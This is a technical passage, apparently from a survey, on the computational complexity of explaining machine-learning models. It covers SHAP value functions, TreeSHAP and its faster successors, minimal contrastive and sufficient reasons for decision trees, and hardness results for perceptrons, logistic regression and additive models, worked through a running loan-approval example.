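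Hidden Markov models can represent all the distributions discussed so far. With a single state, the features are independent. If the state is the identity of a record and never changes, the model represents the empirical distribution of a dataset. If the state is a copy of the parent's value, the model is naive Bayes. The local results for decision trees, linear regression and ensembles of regression trees are as follows.

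| Value function | Independent features | Empirical dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Conditional | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Marzouk and colleagues obtain the polynomial entries for hidden Markov models by translating models and distributions into weighted automata, which process the features in sequence by multiplying matrices. For a single leaf of a decision tree, for example, the probability that the unknown features satisfy the tests on the way to the leaf is a product of matrices, one per feature. Making a feature known changes only that feature's matrix, so we can sum over all $2^n$ sets by adding two matrices for each feature and multiplying the $n$ results, with a factor of $z$ to track set sizes as before. A conditional value is a quotient of two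 such products, and a sum of quotients doesn't factor in this way.

For a dataset, the interventional $v(S)$ is the average, over the records, of the baseline $v(S)$ with that record as the reference. Shapley values are linear in $v$, so the interventional scores are the averages of the baseline scores. A dataset of a thousand records therefore takes a thousand times as much computation as one reference. Conversely, baseline SHAP is interventional SHAP on a dataset with a single record, so on datasets the two are equally hard up to a polynomial factor. Both can be intractable, since Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline SHAP is hard to compute for several kinds of neural network and for tree ensembles that classify by vote.

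They also show that the global versions of baseline and interventional SHAP can be computed in polynomial time for the models in the table. This result has limited use, because they define a global score as the plain average of the local scores, so positive and negative scores cancel. By local accuracy, the global interventional scores always sum to zero. Each of them is zero if the features are independent, and each global conditional score is zero under any distribution. In both cases, averaging $v(S)$ over the population gives the model's average output for every $S$. Global baseline scores need not be zero, because the reference stays fixed.

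The value functions that take less computation measure something different from the conditional one. In the four-record example, the interventional scores are 3/4 for customer status and zero for the other features, which matches the model, since it uses only customer status. The conditional scores are 23/48 for customer status and 13/144 for each of income, home and guarantor, although the model uses none of these three. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object to conditional SHAP for this kind of reason. According to the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they argue that conditional SHAP conflates association with causation and that interventional SHAP is the better choice for almost all uses.

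Conditional SHAP also requires conditional distributions, which are typically unknown and have to be approximated, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The raw records can't replace them when there are many features, because once enough features are fixed, only the applicant's own record matches, or none does. The gap in the table therefore matters somewhat less in practice, since even exact conditional scores would carry the errors of the estimated distribution. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also calls the estimation difficult in general, and notes that some software, including SHAP, uses the interventional version by default.

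Interventional SHAP can evaluate a model on unrealistic inputs. Even where income and home ownership always agree, it tests the lender's rule on people who have one without the other. This is harmless for a rule written by hand, but a trained model was trained on no such people, and its output for them may be arbitrary. Aas, Jullum and Løland therefore prefer conditional values in risk management, arguing that the interventional version can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. Frye and colleagues propose a compromise that fills in the unknown features only with values that fit the data, which again requires a model of which values fit.

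Baseline SHAP needs no distribution, but its scores depend on which reference is chosen. A feature always scores zero if the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. The lender rejects both (0,1,1) and (1,0,0), so either could serve as a typical rejected applicant. With (0,1,1) as the reference, income scores 1 and the other two features score zero. With (1,0,0), income scores zero, and the home and the guarantor score 1/2 each.

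## A single decision tree

A decision tree sends each input to exactly one leaf, so its average output is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each accepting leaf. When features are independent, each of these probabilities is a product with one factor per test on the path. The lender's tree has two accepting leaves. An input reaches the first if $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, which has probability 1/4, and the second if $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and $x_3=1$, which has probability 1/8. The average output is therefore 3/8, as before.

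Averages are easy to compute for a decision tree, so Shapley values with independent features are too. But the general conversion from averages to scores needs $2n$ averages for each feature, and a method designed for trees can take much less computation.

### TreeSHAP

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, to replace a faster method by Saabas. Saabas's method follows the input down the tree and credits each tested feature with the change in the average output at that test. For the lender's applicant, the average rises from 3/8 at the root to 3/4 after the income test and to 1 after the home test, so income gets 3/8, the home gets 1/4 and the guarantor gets nothing. These are the contributions when the features are revealed in only one order, the order in which the tree tests them.

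Lundberg and colleagues show that such scores can fall when a feature becomes more important. In their example, a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. It tests fever first, so the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40. A second model adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, and its tree tests cough first. The Saabas score for cough drops from 40 to 25, although cough now matters more, while the Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

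TreeSHAP treats each leaf as a separate game and adds up the results, which works because Shapley values are linear in $v$. Consider a leaf with output $c$. For each feature $i$ that the tree tests on the way there, let $o_i$ be 1 if the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. Let $z_i$ be the fraction of training records that continue towards the leaf at that test. The leaf's contribution to $v(S)$ is

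$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S)=c\prod_{i\in S}o_i\prod_{i\notin S}z_i,$$

where both products run over the features on the path. Making feature $i$ known replaces $z_i$ with $o_i$ and leaves the other factors alone. If the path has $m$ features, the leaf therefore adds to the score of feature $i$

$$c\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{k!\,(m-k-1)!}{m!}\,e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the coefficient of $y^k$ in the product of $(z_j+o_jy)$ over the other features on the path. The power of $y$ records how many features are known, which is all that the Shapley weights depend on.

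The algorithm multiplies one factor into this product at each test on the way down. At the leaf, it divides out each feature's factor in turn to get the product over the other features. If a path tests the same feature twice, as often happens with numerical features, the algorithm divides out the old factor and multiplies in a combined one.

The lender's second accepting leaf requires $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and $x_3=1$. The applicant owns a home, so $o_2=0$, while $o_1=o_3=1$ and every $z_i$ is 1/2. For $x_1$, the product over the other two features is $\tfrac12(\tfrac12+y)=\tfrac14+\tfrac12y$. Weighting the two coefficients by 1/3 and 1/6 gives a sum of 1/6, and multiplying by $o_1-z_1=1/2$ gives 1/12. Adding the contributions from the two accepting leaves gives the applicant's scores.

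| Accepting leaf | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, $x_3=1$ | 1/12 | −7/24 | 1/12 |
| Total | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The home has a negative score at the second leaf because owning one keeps the applicant out of it.

A path of depth $D$ has at most $D$ features, and dividing out each one takes on the order of $D$ steps. For $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each, the running time is on the order of $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^n$ for evaluating the Shapley formula directly. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

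This version of TreeSHAP is called path-dependent because it takes the $z_i$ from record counts stored along the tree's paths. The interventional version compares the applicant with one reference record at a time, and sets $z_i$ to 1 if the reference's value leads towards the leaf and to 0 otherwise. Suppose that $a$ features on a path lead only the applicant towards the leaf, $b$ features lead only the reference there, and no feature leads both away. The mixed input then reaches the leaf exactly when all of the $a$ features are known and none of the $b$ features are. In a random order, each of the $a$ features completes this condition with probability $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$, and each of the $b$ features breaks it with probability $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. These probabilities are the leaf's contributions to the scores, with a minus sign for the $b$ features.

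With the reference (0,0,0), the lender's first accepting leaf contributes 1/2 each to income and the home. The second contributes 1/6 each to income and the guarantor and −1/3 to the home. The totals are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the home and the guarantor, matching the baseline scores found earlier. Averaging over a dataset requires one such calculation per record, which can be slow for large datasets. The path-dependent version needs only the stored counts. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that this efficiency has made it the most widely used version in practice.

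### What the path-dependent version computes

Lundberg and colleagues presented path-dependent TreeSHAP as an exact algorithm for conditional SHAP. Users pointed out in online discussions that it was not, and Van den Broeck and colleagues published a counterexample. Their dataset has two features and six records: (0,0) and (1,1) occur twice each, and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. The tree tests $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. Suppose we know only that $x_2=0$. Two of the three matching records have $x_1=0$, so the conditional average is

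$$\tfrac23f(0,0)+\tfrac13f(1,0).$$

TreeSHAP gives both outputs a weight of 1/2. At the root, $x_1$ is unknown, so the algorithm weights the two branches by their numbers of training records, which are equal. It uses the known value of $x_2$ only at the tests on $x_2$ further down, after the weights for $x_1$ are fixed.

The algorithm computes the exact Shapley values of a different value function, which depends on how the tree arranges its tests. To see how this affects the scores, suppose the model accepts only (1,1) and we want to explain that decision. The rule and the dataset are both symmetric in the two features.

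| Scores for the input (1,1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests $x_1$ first | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests $x_2$ first | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Conditional or interventional | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The path-dependent scores satisfy the Shapley axioms for their own value function, but they are still biased toward whichever feature the tree tests first. This bias is a milder form of the problem that Lundberg and colleagues identified in the Saabas method. It disappears if the features are exactly independent in the training records, because the branch fractions then don't depend on the other tests.

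An efficient correction is unlikely, because conditional SHAP is #P-hard to compute on datasets. Van den Broeck and colleagues note that it remains #P-hard even if a tree also defines the distribution, since a tree can represent any dataset. Such a tree tests the columns in order, with one complete path for each distinct record and a zero-probability leaf wherever a branch matches no record. It is at most twice the size of the dataset.

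Interventional Shapley values depend only on the function the tree computes and the reference data, so two trees that compute the same function always get the same scores, even if they arrange their tests differently.

### Faster algorithms

Most later work computes the path-dependent scores faster without changing their definition. Wettenstein and colleagues compare several such algorithms. FastTreeSHAP v2 and Woodelf reduce the factor $D^2$ to $D$, but their preprocessing takes time exponential in the depth. Linear TreeSHAP also avoids the factor $D^2$, but rounding errors affect its results. It stores the product polynomial as a list of values, and recovering a weighted sum of its coefficients from those values can magnify small errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes an earlier version of Linear TreeSHAP that is even less stable.

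*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* avoids the coefficients by writing the Shapley value as an integral. Give each feature an independent arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1, and reveal the features in order of arrival. Every order is then equally likely. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, each other feature is already known with probability $p$, independently of the rest. A leaf's contribution to the score is therefore

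$$c\,(o_i-z_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl((1-p)z_j+p\,o_j\bigr)\,dp.$$

For $x_1$ at the lender's second accepting leaf, this is $\tfrac12\int_0^1\tfrac{1-p}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1+p}{2}\,dp=\tfrac1{12}$, as before.

The integrand is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can compute the integral exactly from the integrand's values at a few points. Eight points are enough for degree 15, which covers paths with up to 16 different features. For longer paths, Wettenstein and colleagues found that the error with eight points stayed below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. With the number of points fixed at eight, the running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, with no extra factor for depth.

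On 12 benchmark models, their program was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. It has replaced TreeSHAP in XGBoost's code, a popular library for tree ensembles. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports speedups of 15 to 30 times over the SHAP software on text-classification models, and 2 to 4 times over Linear TreeSHAP.

### The smallest change

Finding the smallest change that reverses a tree's decision requires only one pass from the leaves to the root. Barceló and colleagues assign each node $u$ a number $m_u$, the fewest features one must change to get from $u$ to a leaf with the opposite decision. A leaf with the opposite decision has $m_u=0$, and a leaf with the present decision has $m_u=\infty$. At a node that tests feature $i$, with children $u_0$ and $u_1$ for the values 0 and 1,

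$$m_u=\min\bigl([x_i=1]+m_{u_0},\ [x_i=0]+m_{u_1}\bigr).$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so it adds one change only when the path leaves the applicant's own branch.

For the lender's applicant (1,1,1), the rejecting leaves start at 0 and the accepting leaves at $\infty$.

| Node | Change the feature | Keep the feature | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests $x_3$ | 1 + 0 | ∞ | 1 |
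| Tests $x_2$ | 1 + 1 | ∞ | 2 |
| Tests $x_1$ | 1 + 0 | 2 | 1 |

The value at the root is 1, so changing one feature is enough to change the tree's output. Following the choices that gave each minimum down from the root leads to the altered input (0,1,1). If the features have unequal weights, taking the branch that the original input does not follow adds the weight of the tested feature instead of 1.

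The recursion assumes that no path tests the same feature twice, since it might otherwise count a change to one feature twice. Paths often test a numerical feature more than once, but we can then go through the leaves instead. The tests on the way to a leaf restrict each feature to an interval, and the smallest change that reaches the leaf moves each feature that lies outside its interval just far enough to enter it. The smallest such change over all leaves with the desired decision gives the nearest counterfactual, provided that the total distance is a sum of separate distances for the features.

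### Listing the reasons

The same idea gives every subset-minimal contrastive reason. For each leaf with the opposite decision, we list the features on its path whose tests the applicant fails. Any change that reverses the decision must lead to one of these leaves, so it must include all the features listed for that leaf. The subset-minimal contrastive reasons are therefore the sets that remain after we delete every set that contains another. The lender's two rejecting leaves give {1} and {2,3}. Neither contains the other, so both remain.

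Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that all subset-minimal contrastive reasons for a tree can be listed in polynomial time. This is possible because there are never more of them than the tree has leaves, and comparing all pairs of candidate sets to find the minimal ones takes polynomial time. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, treat trees with several classes and numerical features, dividing each numerical feature into intervals at the tree's thresholds. They also cover decision graphs, in which branches can merge. For these graphs, they can list the shortest contrastive reasons in time polynomial in the length of the list.

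Sufficient reasons can be far more numerous. Audemard and colleagues trained a tree on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found an image with 482,185,073,664 subset-minimal sufficient reasons. They also proved that even shallow trees can have exponentially many.

The features tested along an input's path are enough to determine the decision, but many of them can be unnecessary. In an example by Audemard and colleagues, a tree recognizes a kind of orchid from four yes/no features. The path for one plant tests all four, but its flowers' fragrance and its growth habit are enough to determine the decision.

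The list of contrastive reasons helps here because a set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with each of them. For the orchid, the contrastive reasons are {4}, {1,2} and {1,3}. Feature 4 belongs to every sufficient reason because {4} is a contrastive reason. Dropping features one at a time, as for contrastive reasons, gives one subset-minimal sufficient reason. A feature can be dropped if the remaining ones still include at least one from every set on the list. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) also classify this problem as solvable in polynomial time for a single tree in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*.

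Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, and Barceló and colleagues prove that the corresponding yes/no problem is NP-complete. Their proof uses the dominating set problem for directed graphs without cycles, which is to decide whether we can choose at most $k$ vertices so that every other vertex has an arrow coming from a chosen one.

The construction numbers the vertices so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one, and gives each vertex a yes/no feature. The tree tests the vertices from the highest number to the lowest, continuing as long as the values are 1, and accepts if all of them are 1. If vertex $i$ has the value 0, the tree moves to a side branch that tests only the vertices with arrows into $i$. This branch accepts if at least one of them is 1 and rejects otherwise. These vertices have lower numbers than $i$, so the tree has not tested them yet, and no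 path tests a feature twice.

The tree accepts the all-ones input. To reach the rejecting leaf for vertex $i$, we must change $i$ and every vertex with an arrow into $i$. A sufficient reason must therefore contain at least one of these vertices for every $i$, which is the definition of a dominating set. For a graph with arrows 1→2 and 2→3, the sets of vertices we must change are {1}, {1,2} and {2,3}, so the smallest sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}. The tree has at most on the order of $n^2$ nodes, so a fast method for finding smallest sufficient reasons would also give a fast method for finding smallest dominating sets.

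Thus all the contrastive reasons are easy to compute, but having them does not make it easy to find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. However, repeatedly choosing the feature that appears in the most contrastive reasons not yet covered gives a sufficient set at most about $1+\ln L$ times as large as the smallest.

### Requiring a realistic change

The smallest change that alters a classification may produce an input that never occurs. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study the case where the altered input must also pass a realism test, a second classifier that labels inputs as realistic or unrealistic. How hard an explanation is to compute then depends on the form of both the test and the model.

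If the model and the test for realism are both trees, the problem stays easy. For each leaf of the model with the opposite decision and each leaf of the test that means "realistic", we check whether one input could follow both paths. If so, we count the features the applicant would have to change to follow them. The smallest count is the answer, and the number of pairs is at most the product of the two trees' leaf counts.

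Suppose income and home ownership always agree in the population. A small tree can check whether an input satisfies this constraint by testing $x_1$ and then $x_2$. The lender's applicant can no longer lose only her income, and (1,0,0) is also unrealistic, so the smallest realistic change that reverses the decision is to lose both her income and her home. Sufficient reasons, however, can become smaller because they have fewer cases to rule out. Income alone now guarantees acceptance, because everyone with an income also has a home.

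In practice, a tree may not be able to distinguish realistic inputs from unrealistic ones. Amir and colleagues point out that modelling the data is often harder than the original prediction task, so the test for realistic inputs may have to be a neural network. Explanations then become hard to compute, even for a tree.

| Problem for a tree | No test or a tree as the test | Neural network as the test |
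|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete |

These are the same complexities as for explaining a neural network directly. To prove hardness for minimum change required, Amir and colleagues start with any network $g$ and input $x$. They build a tree that accepts only $x$, which takes $n$ tests, and a realism test that passes exactly the inputs $z$ with $g(z)\ne g(x)$. The smallest realistic change to $x$ that flips the tree's decision is then the smallest change that flips the network's decision. The realism test labels $x$ as unrealistic, which would be odd for a real person's data, but adding an exception for $x$ doesn't affect the argument.

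Minimum change required is easy for weighted thresholds without a test, but Amir and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-complete with a test, even if the test is another weighted threshold. For positive whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and a target $t$, suppose the model accepts if $\sum a_ix_i\ge t$ and the test passes if $\sum a_ix_i\le t$. A realistic change from the rejected input $(0,\dots,0)$ to an accepted one must select numbers that sum to exactly $t$. Deciding whether some selection of at most $k$ numbers sums to $t$ is NP-complete, although it is hard only when the numbers have many digits.

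The problem remains easy for a tree with a weighted threshold as its test. For each leaf with the opposite decision, we set the features on its path to the values the path requires. If the resulting input fails the test, we change the remaining features one at a time, starting with those that raise the weighted sum most, until the input passes or no remaining change would raise the sum.

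## Linear, logistic and additive models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The lender's rule can take this form, accepting when the score $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ is at least 3. Rewriting such a rule as a decision tree can make it exponentially larger, so linear models need algorithms of their own.

The smallest change that reverses a linear model's decision is always easy to find. Shapley values are also easy to compute if the features are independent and the model outputs the score itself, as in linear regression. If the model outputs a decision or a probability based on that score, computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard.

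### Three outputs from one score

In linear regression, $f(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_ix_i$. Let $\bar x_i$ be the average of feature $i$ in the population. Making the feature known replaces $w_i\bar x_i$ with $w_ix_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The feature therefore adds the same amount to every set $S$, and its Shapley value is that amount:

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i).$$

Van den Broeck and colleagues credit this closed form to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014). It holds for interventional SHAP even when features are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It fails for conditional SHAP, because learning one feature's value also shifts the averages of the others.

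Two common models apply one more step to the score. A perceptron compares it with a threshold and outputs a decision. Logistic regression passes it through the curve $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and outputs a probability. The lender's applicant has these Shapley values under the three outputs:

| Output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
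| Probability, $\sigma(2x_1+x_2+x_3-2.5)$ | 0.214 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.410 |
| Decision, 1 if the score is at least 3 | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.625 |

In the last two rows, how much a feature adds depends on which other features are already known. For example, the guarantor always adds 0.5 to the expected score, but it adds nothing to the decision once the income and the home are known.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to explain the score instead of the decision. For logistic regression, the score is the log-odds. The closed form then applies, but the resulting Shapley values do not depend on the threshold. Suppose the lender raises the threshold to 4, so that only applicants with all three features get a loan. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 7/24 for the decision, while the values for the score are still 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

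### Knapsacks and equal splits

Barceló and colleagues prove that counting a perceptron's accepted inputs is #P-hard by starting from the knapsack problem. In the counting version, we are given items of sizes $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and count the subsets that fit in a bag of capacity $k$. Subtracting the count for capacity $k-1$ from the count for capacity $k$ gives the number of subsets whose sizes add up to exactly $k$. Counting those subsets is already known to be #P-complete, so counting the subsets that fit is #P-complete too.

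We can build a perceptron with weights $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that accepts an input if its score is at least $k+1$. Each input selects the items whose features equal 1, and the perceptron rejects it exactly when those items fit in the bag. So the number of subsets that fit is $2^n$ minus the number of accepted inputs. The lender's rule corresponds to items of sizes 2, 1 and 1 and a bag of capacity 2. It accepts three inputs, so five subsets fit. Three subsets fit in a bag of capacity 1, which leaves two with a total size of exactly 2.

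With uniform independent features, the number of accepted inputs can be calculated from the Shapley values of a decision, so computing these values for perceptrons is #P-hard too. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) uses the same knapsack problem to show that SHAP scores can be hard to compute for the parameters of a function that ranks items. For Shapley values not defined by averaging over a distribution, it uses a "knapsack game", in which a group wins if it contains one special player and its other members fit in the bag. The number of subsets that fit can then be calculated from the Shapley values of several related games.

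Logistic regression has no sharp cut-off, so its average output is not simply a count. Van den Broeck and colleagues reduce from the counting version of number partitioning, which is to count the sets $S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}$ with $\sum_{i\in S}k_i=c$, given whole numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ with total $2c$. As in their proof for naive Bayes distributions, they use the weights $w_i=mk_i$ and $w_0=-m(c+\tfrac12)$, with $m$ large enough that the logistic curve is very steep and approximates a cut-off.

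As in that proof, the outputs for a set and its complement add up to about 1, unless the two have equal sums, in which case both outputs are close to 0. Each equal split therefore lowers the average output below 1/2 by a fixed amount. If $P$ is the number of sets that sum to $c$, then

$$P\approx 2^n\bigl(1-2\,\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr).$$

For the numbers 2, 1 and 1, the model is $\sigma\bigl(m(2x_1+x_2+x_3-\tfrac52)\bigr)$, which approaches the lender's rule as $m$ grows. The model's average approaches 3/8, and the formula gives $P=2$, which counts the sets {2} and {1,1}.

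Since $P$ is a whole number, a close enough approximation determines it exactly. The logistic curve approaches 0 and 1 exponentially fast, so an $m$ proportional to $n$ is enough, and the weights are only slightly longer than the original numbers. The average is over the uniform distribution, so computing exact Shapley values for logistic regression is #P-hard even for that distribution.

Baseline SHAP can be hard to compute for perceptrons too. For a perceptron with positive weights, the input (1,…,1) and the reference (0,…,0), a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature never changes the decision. In the rule "accept if $2x_1+2x_2+x_3\ge4$", for instance, $x_3$ has a positive weight but never changes the decision, because the first two terms add up to 0, 2 or 4. Deciding whether a feature is of this kind is coNP-complete. This is known in voting theory as the dummy player problem,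 and Marzouk and colleagues use it to show that baseline SHAP is hard to compute for neural networks with sigmoid units.

Shapley values can be hard to compute even when the output doesn't level off. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) studies the value function $v(S)=\max(0,\sum_{i\in S}w_i-c)$, which is zero up to a cut-off and linear above it. Suppose one weight is 1, the others are even, and $c$ is half the total weight, rounded up. The Shapley value of the feature with weight 1 is then exactly 1/2, unless the other weights can be split into two groups with equal sums, which makes it smaller. For example, it is 5/12 for the weights 2, 2, 4 and 1. Deciding whether the value is below 1/2 is therefore NP-complete.

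### The smallest change

Shapley values depend on how many sums fall on each side of the threshold. To find the smallest change that alters the classification, we only need to know how far a given number of feature flips can move one sum.

For an accepted input, flipping feature $i$ lowers the score by $w_i$ if $x_i=1$ and by $-w_i$ if $x_i=0$. Barceló and colleagues rank the features by this amount and flip them in order, largest first, until the decision changes. No other choice of $k$ features lowers the score more than the top $k$, so the first $k$ that changes the decision is the minimum number of flips. For a rejected input, they rank the features by how much each flip raises the score.

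The lender's applicant has a score of 4. Flipping income lowers it by 2, and flipping either of the other features lowers it by 1. Flipping income first brings the score to 2, which is below 3, so {1} is the smallest contrastive reason. Someone who has only a guarantor has a score of 1. Gaining an income adds 2, gaining a home adds 1 and losing the guarantor subtracts 1, so income is again flipped first, which raises the score to 3, enough for acceptance.

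The argument relies on a single ranking of the features, so it fails for an ensemble of even two linear models, which may rank the features differently. It also assumes that every flip has the same cost. With the earlier costs of 5 for income and 1 for each other feature, income still ranks first, although changing the other two features costs only 2 in total. Finding the lowest-cost set of flips that moves the score far enough is a knapsack problem. It is NP-hard in general, but it can be solved efficiently with a table like the one below if either the weights or the costs are small whole numbers.

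The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. We keep features from the top and let the rest take whichever values lower the score most. Keeping only income guarantees a score of at least 2, and keeping the home as well guarantees at least 3, so {1,2} is sufficient and no single feature is. For decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, although Shapley values are easy to compute when features are independent. For perceptrons, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find, but Shapley values are hard to compute even when features are independent.

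### Small weights and approximate counts

Both reductions need weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, we can count the accepted inputs by adding one feature at a time and recording how many inputs give each partial sum.

| Features included | Sum 0 | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 | Sum 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ (weight 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
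| $x_1,x_2$ (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ (weight 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each entry is the sum of two entries in the row above. The one directly above counts the inputs where the new feature is 0, and the one $w_i$ places to the left of that counts the inputs where it is 1. The last row shows 2 + 1 = 3 inputs with a score of at least 3, so the average output is 3/8. If a weight is negative, we can replace $x_i$ with $1-x_i$ and adjust the threshold.

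The table needs a column for every possible sum. A model with 50 features needs at most 5,001 columns if its weights go up to 100, but it could need more than $10^{20}$ if they have 20 digits. This is why counting is #P-complete for perceptrons in general but takes polynomial time when the weights are small whole numbers, as Barceló and colleagues prove.

If the features have unequal probabilities, the entries become probabilities, and we multiply the two terms by $1-p_i$ and $p_i$ before adding them. For logistic regression, we multiply each entry in the last row by the logistic curve's value at that entry's sum, then add the results. The table therefore gives the average output of either model under any product distribution, and these averages determine the Shapley values.

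We can also get the Shapley values from the table more directly, by using powers of $z$ to record how many features are known. To score $x_1$ for the lender's applicant, we make a table for the other two features. Each adds 0 to the sum with weight 1/2. It adds 1 with weight $\tfrac12+z$, since it is either unknown and happens to be 1, or known. The entries for the sums 0, 1 and 2 are therefore

$$\tfrac14,\qquad \tfrac12+z,\qquad \bigl(\tfrac12+z\bigr)^2.$$

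With $x_1=1$, the lender accepts if the other two features add up to at least 1. The last two entries sum to $\tfrac34+2z+z^2$, whose coefficients are the totals of $v(S\cup\{1\})$ found earlier. With $x_1=0$, the lender never accepts, so leaving $x_1$ unknown halves these totals. The score is 11/24, as before.

Trained models rarely have whole-number weights, but we can round them. Suppose a perceptron has 100 yes/no features and weights between −10 and 10. If we round the weights to three decimals and multiply everything by 1,000, the table has about 100 million entries, which is manageable. Rounding moves the score by at most 0.05, so it can only change decisions for inputs whose score is within 0.05 of the threshold. The Shapley values we compute are exact for the rounded model and may differ from those of the original.

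Barceló and colleagues prove that a deterministic algorithm can approximate how many completions of a partial input a perceptron accepts, even when the perceptron has large weights. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative error. They convert the perceptron into a knapsack problem and apply a known algorithm for approximate knapsack counting. For neural networks with hidden layers, no such approximation scheme exists unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

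With uniform features, this gives a good estimate of any single $v(S)$, but not necessarily of a Shapley value, which is an average of differences between values of $v$. If a feature raises $v$ from 0.500 to 0.501, a 1% error in either number is about five times the difference between them.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each term $w_ix_i$ with a function of that feature:

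$$\beta_0+\beta_1f_1(x_1)+\dots+\beta_nf_n(x_n).$$

A generalized additive model (GAM) computes a sum of components $f_i$, each a function of one feature. In regression the sum is the output, and in classification the model compares it with a threshold. A lender could use a GAM in which the score rises with age up to 50 and falls after that. GAMs are considered interpretable partly because one can plot each $f_i$ separately. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines whether explanations of GAMs are also easy to compute, assuming independent features.

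The components of an additive model can be splines, which are curves made by joining pieces of cubic polynomials. Neural additive models instead use a small neural network for each feature, and explainable boosting machines use a weighted sum of decision trees for each feature.

| Possible values of each feature | Components | Minimum change required | Shapley values, regression | Shapley values, classification |
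|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed values | Any | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Large whole numbers or real numbers | Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Large whole numbers or real numbers | Neural networks or boosted trees | NP-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Every entry in the last column is #P-hard because perceptrons are a special case of GAMs. When features have only a few values and the terms are small whole numbers, a table of partial sums again makes the computation fast.

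The other two columns depend on how easily we can analyze each component separately. To find the smallest change to an accepted input, we rank the features by how far $\beta_if_i(x_i)$ can fall from its current value to its minimum, then change them in order, starting with the largest drop. For regression, the Shapley value is $\beta_i\bigl(f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i]\bigr)$. (The paper's appendix includes an extra factor of $1/n$, which is a mistake because the scores would then violate local accuracy.) We therefore need only the minimum, maximum and average of each component.

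If a feature has only a few values, we can try them all. A spline reaches its extremes at the ends of its pieces or where its slope is zero, and we can find the points of zero slope by solving a quadratic equation. Its average is an integral that is easy to compute for common distributions.

A neural network can be hard to analyze even if it has only one input, because a single large number can encode many yes/no features. Bassan and colleagues base their hardness proof on a network that decodes such a number into bits. For a whole number $x$ between 0 and $2^n-1$, one way to get the leading bit is

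$$b=\max(0,\,x-2^{n-1}+1)-\max(0,\,x-2^{n-1}),$$

which is 1 if $x\ge2^{n-1}$ and 0 otherwise. The network then subtracts $2^{n-1}b$ and repeats the step for the next bit. With $n=3$, the number 5 gives 1, 0 and 1. This takes only a few neurons per bit, and the remaining layers can evaluate any logical formula on the result.

Changing this one feature can therefore make the formula true exactly when it is satisfiable, so computing the minimum change required is NP-hard. The component's average over all $2^n$ numbers is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$, so computing Shapley values is #P-hard even for regression. For real-valued inputs, the network also needs a penalty that stops fractional values from producing false solutions.

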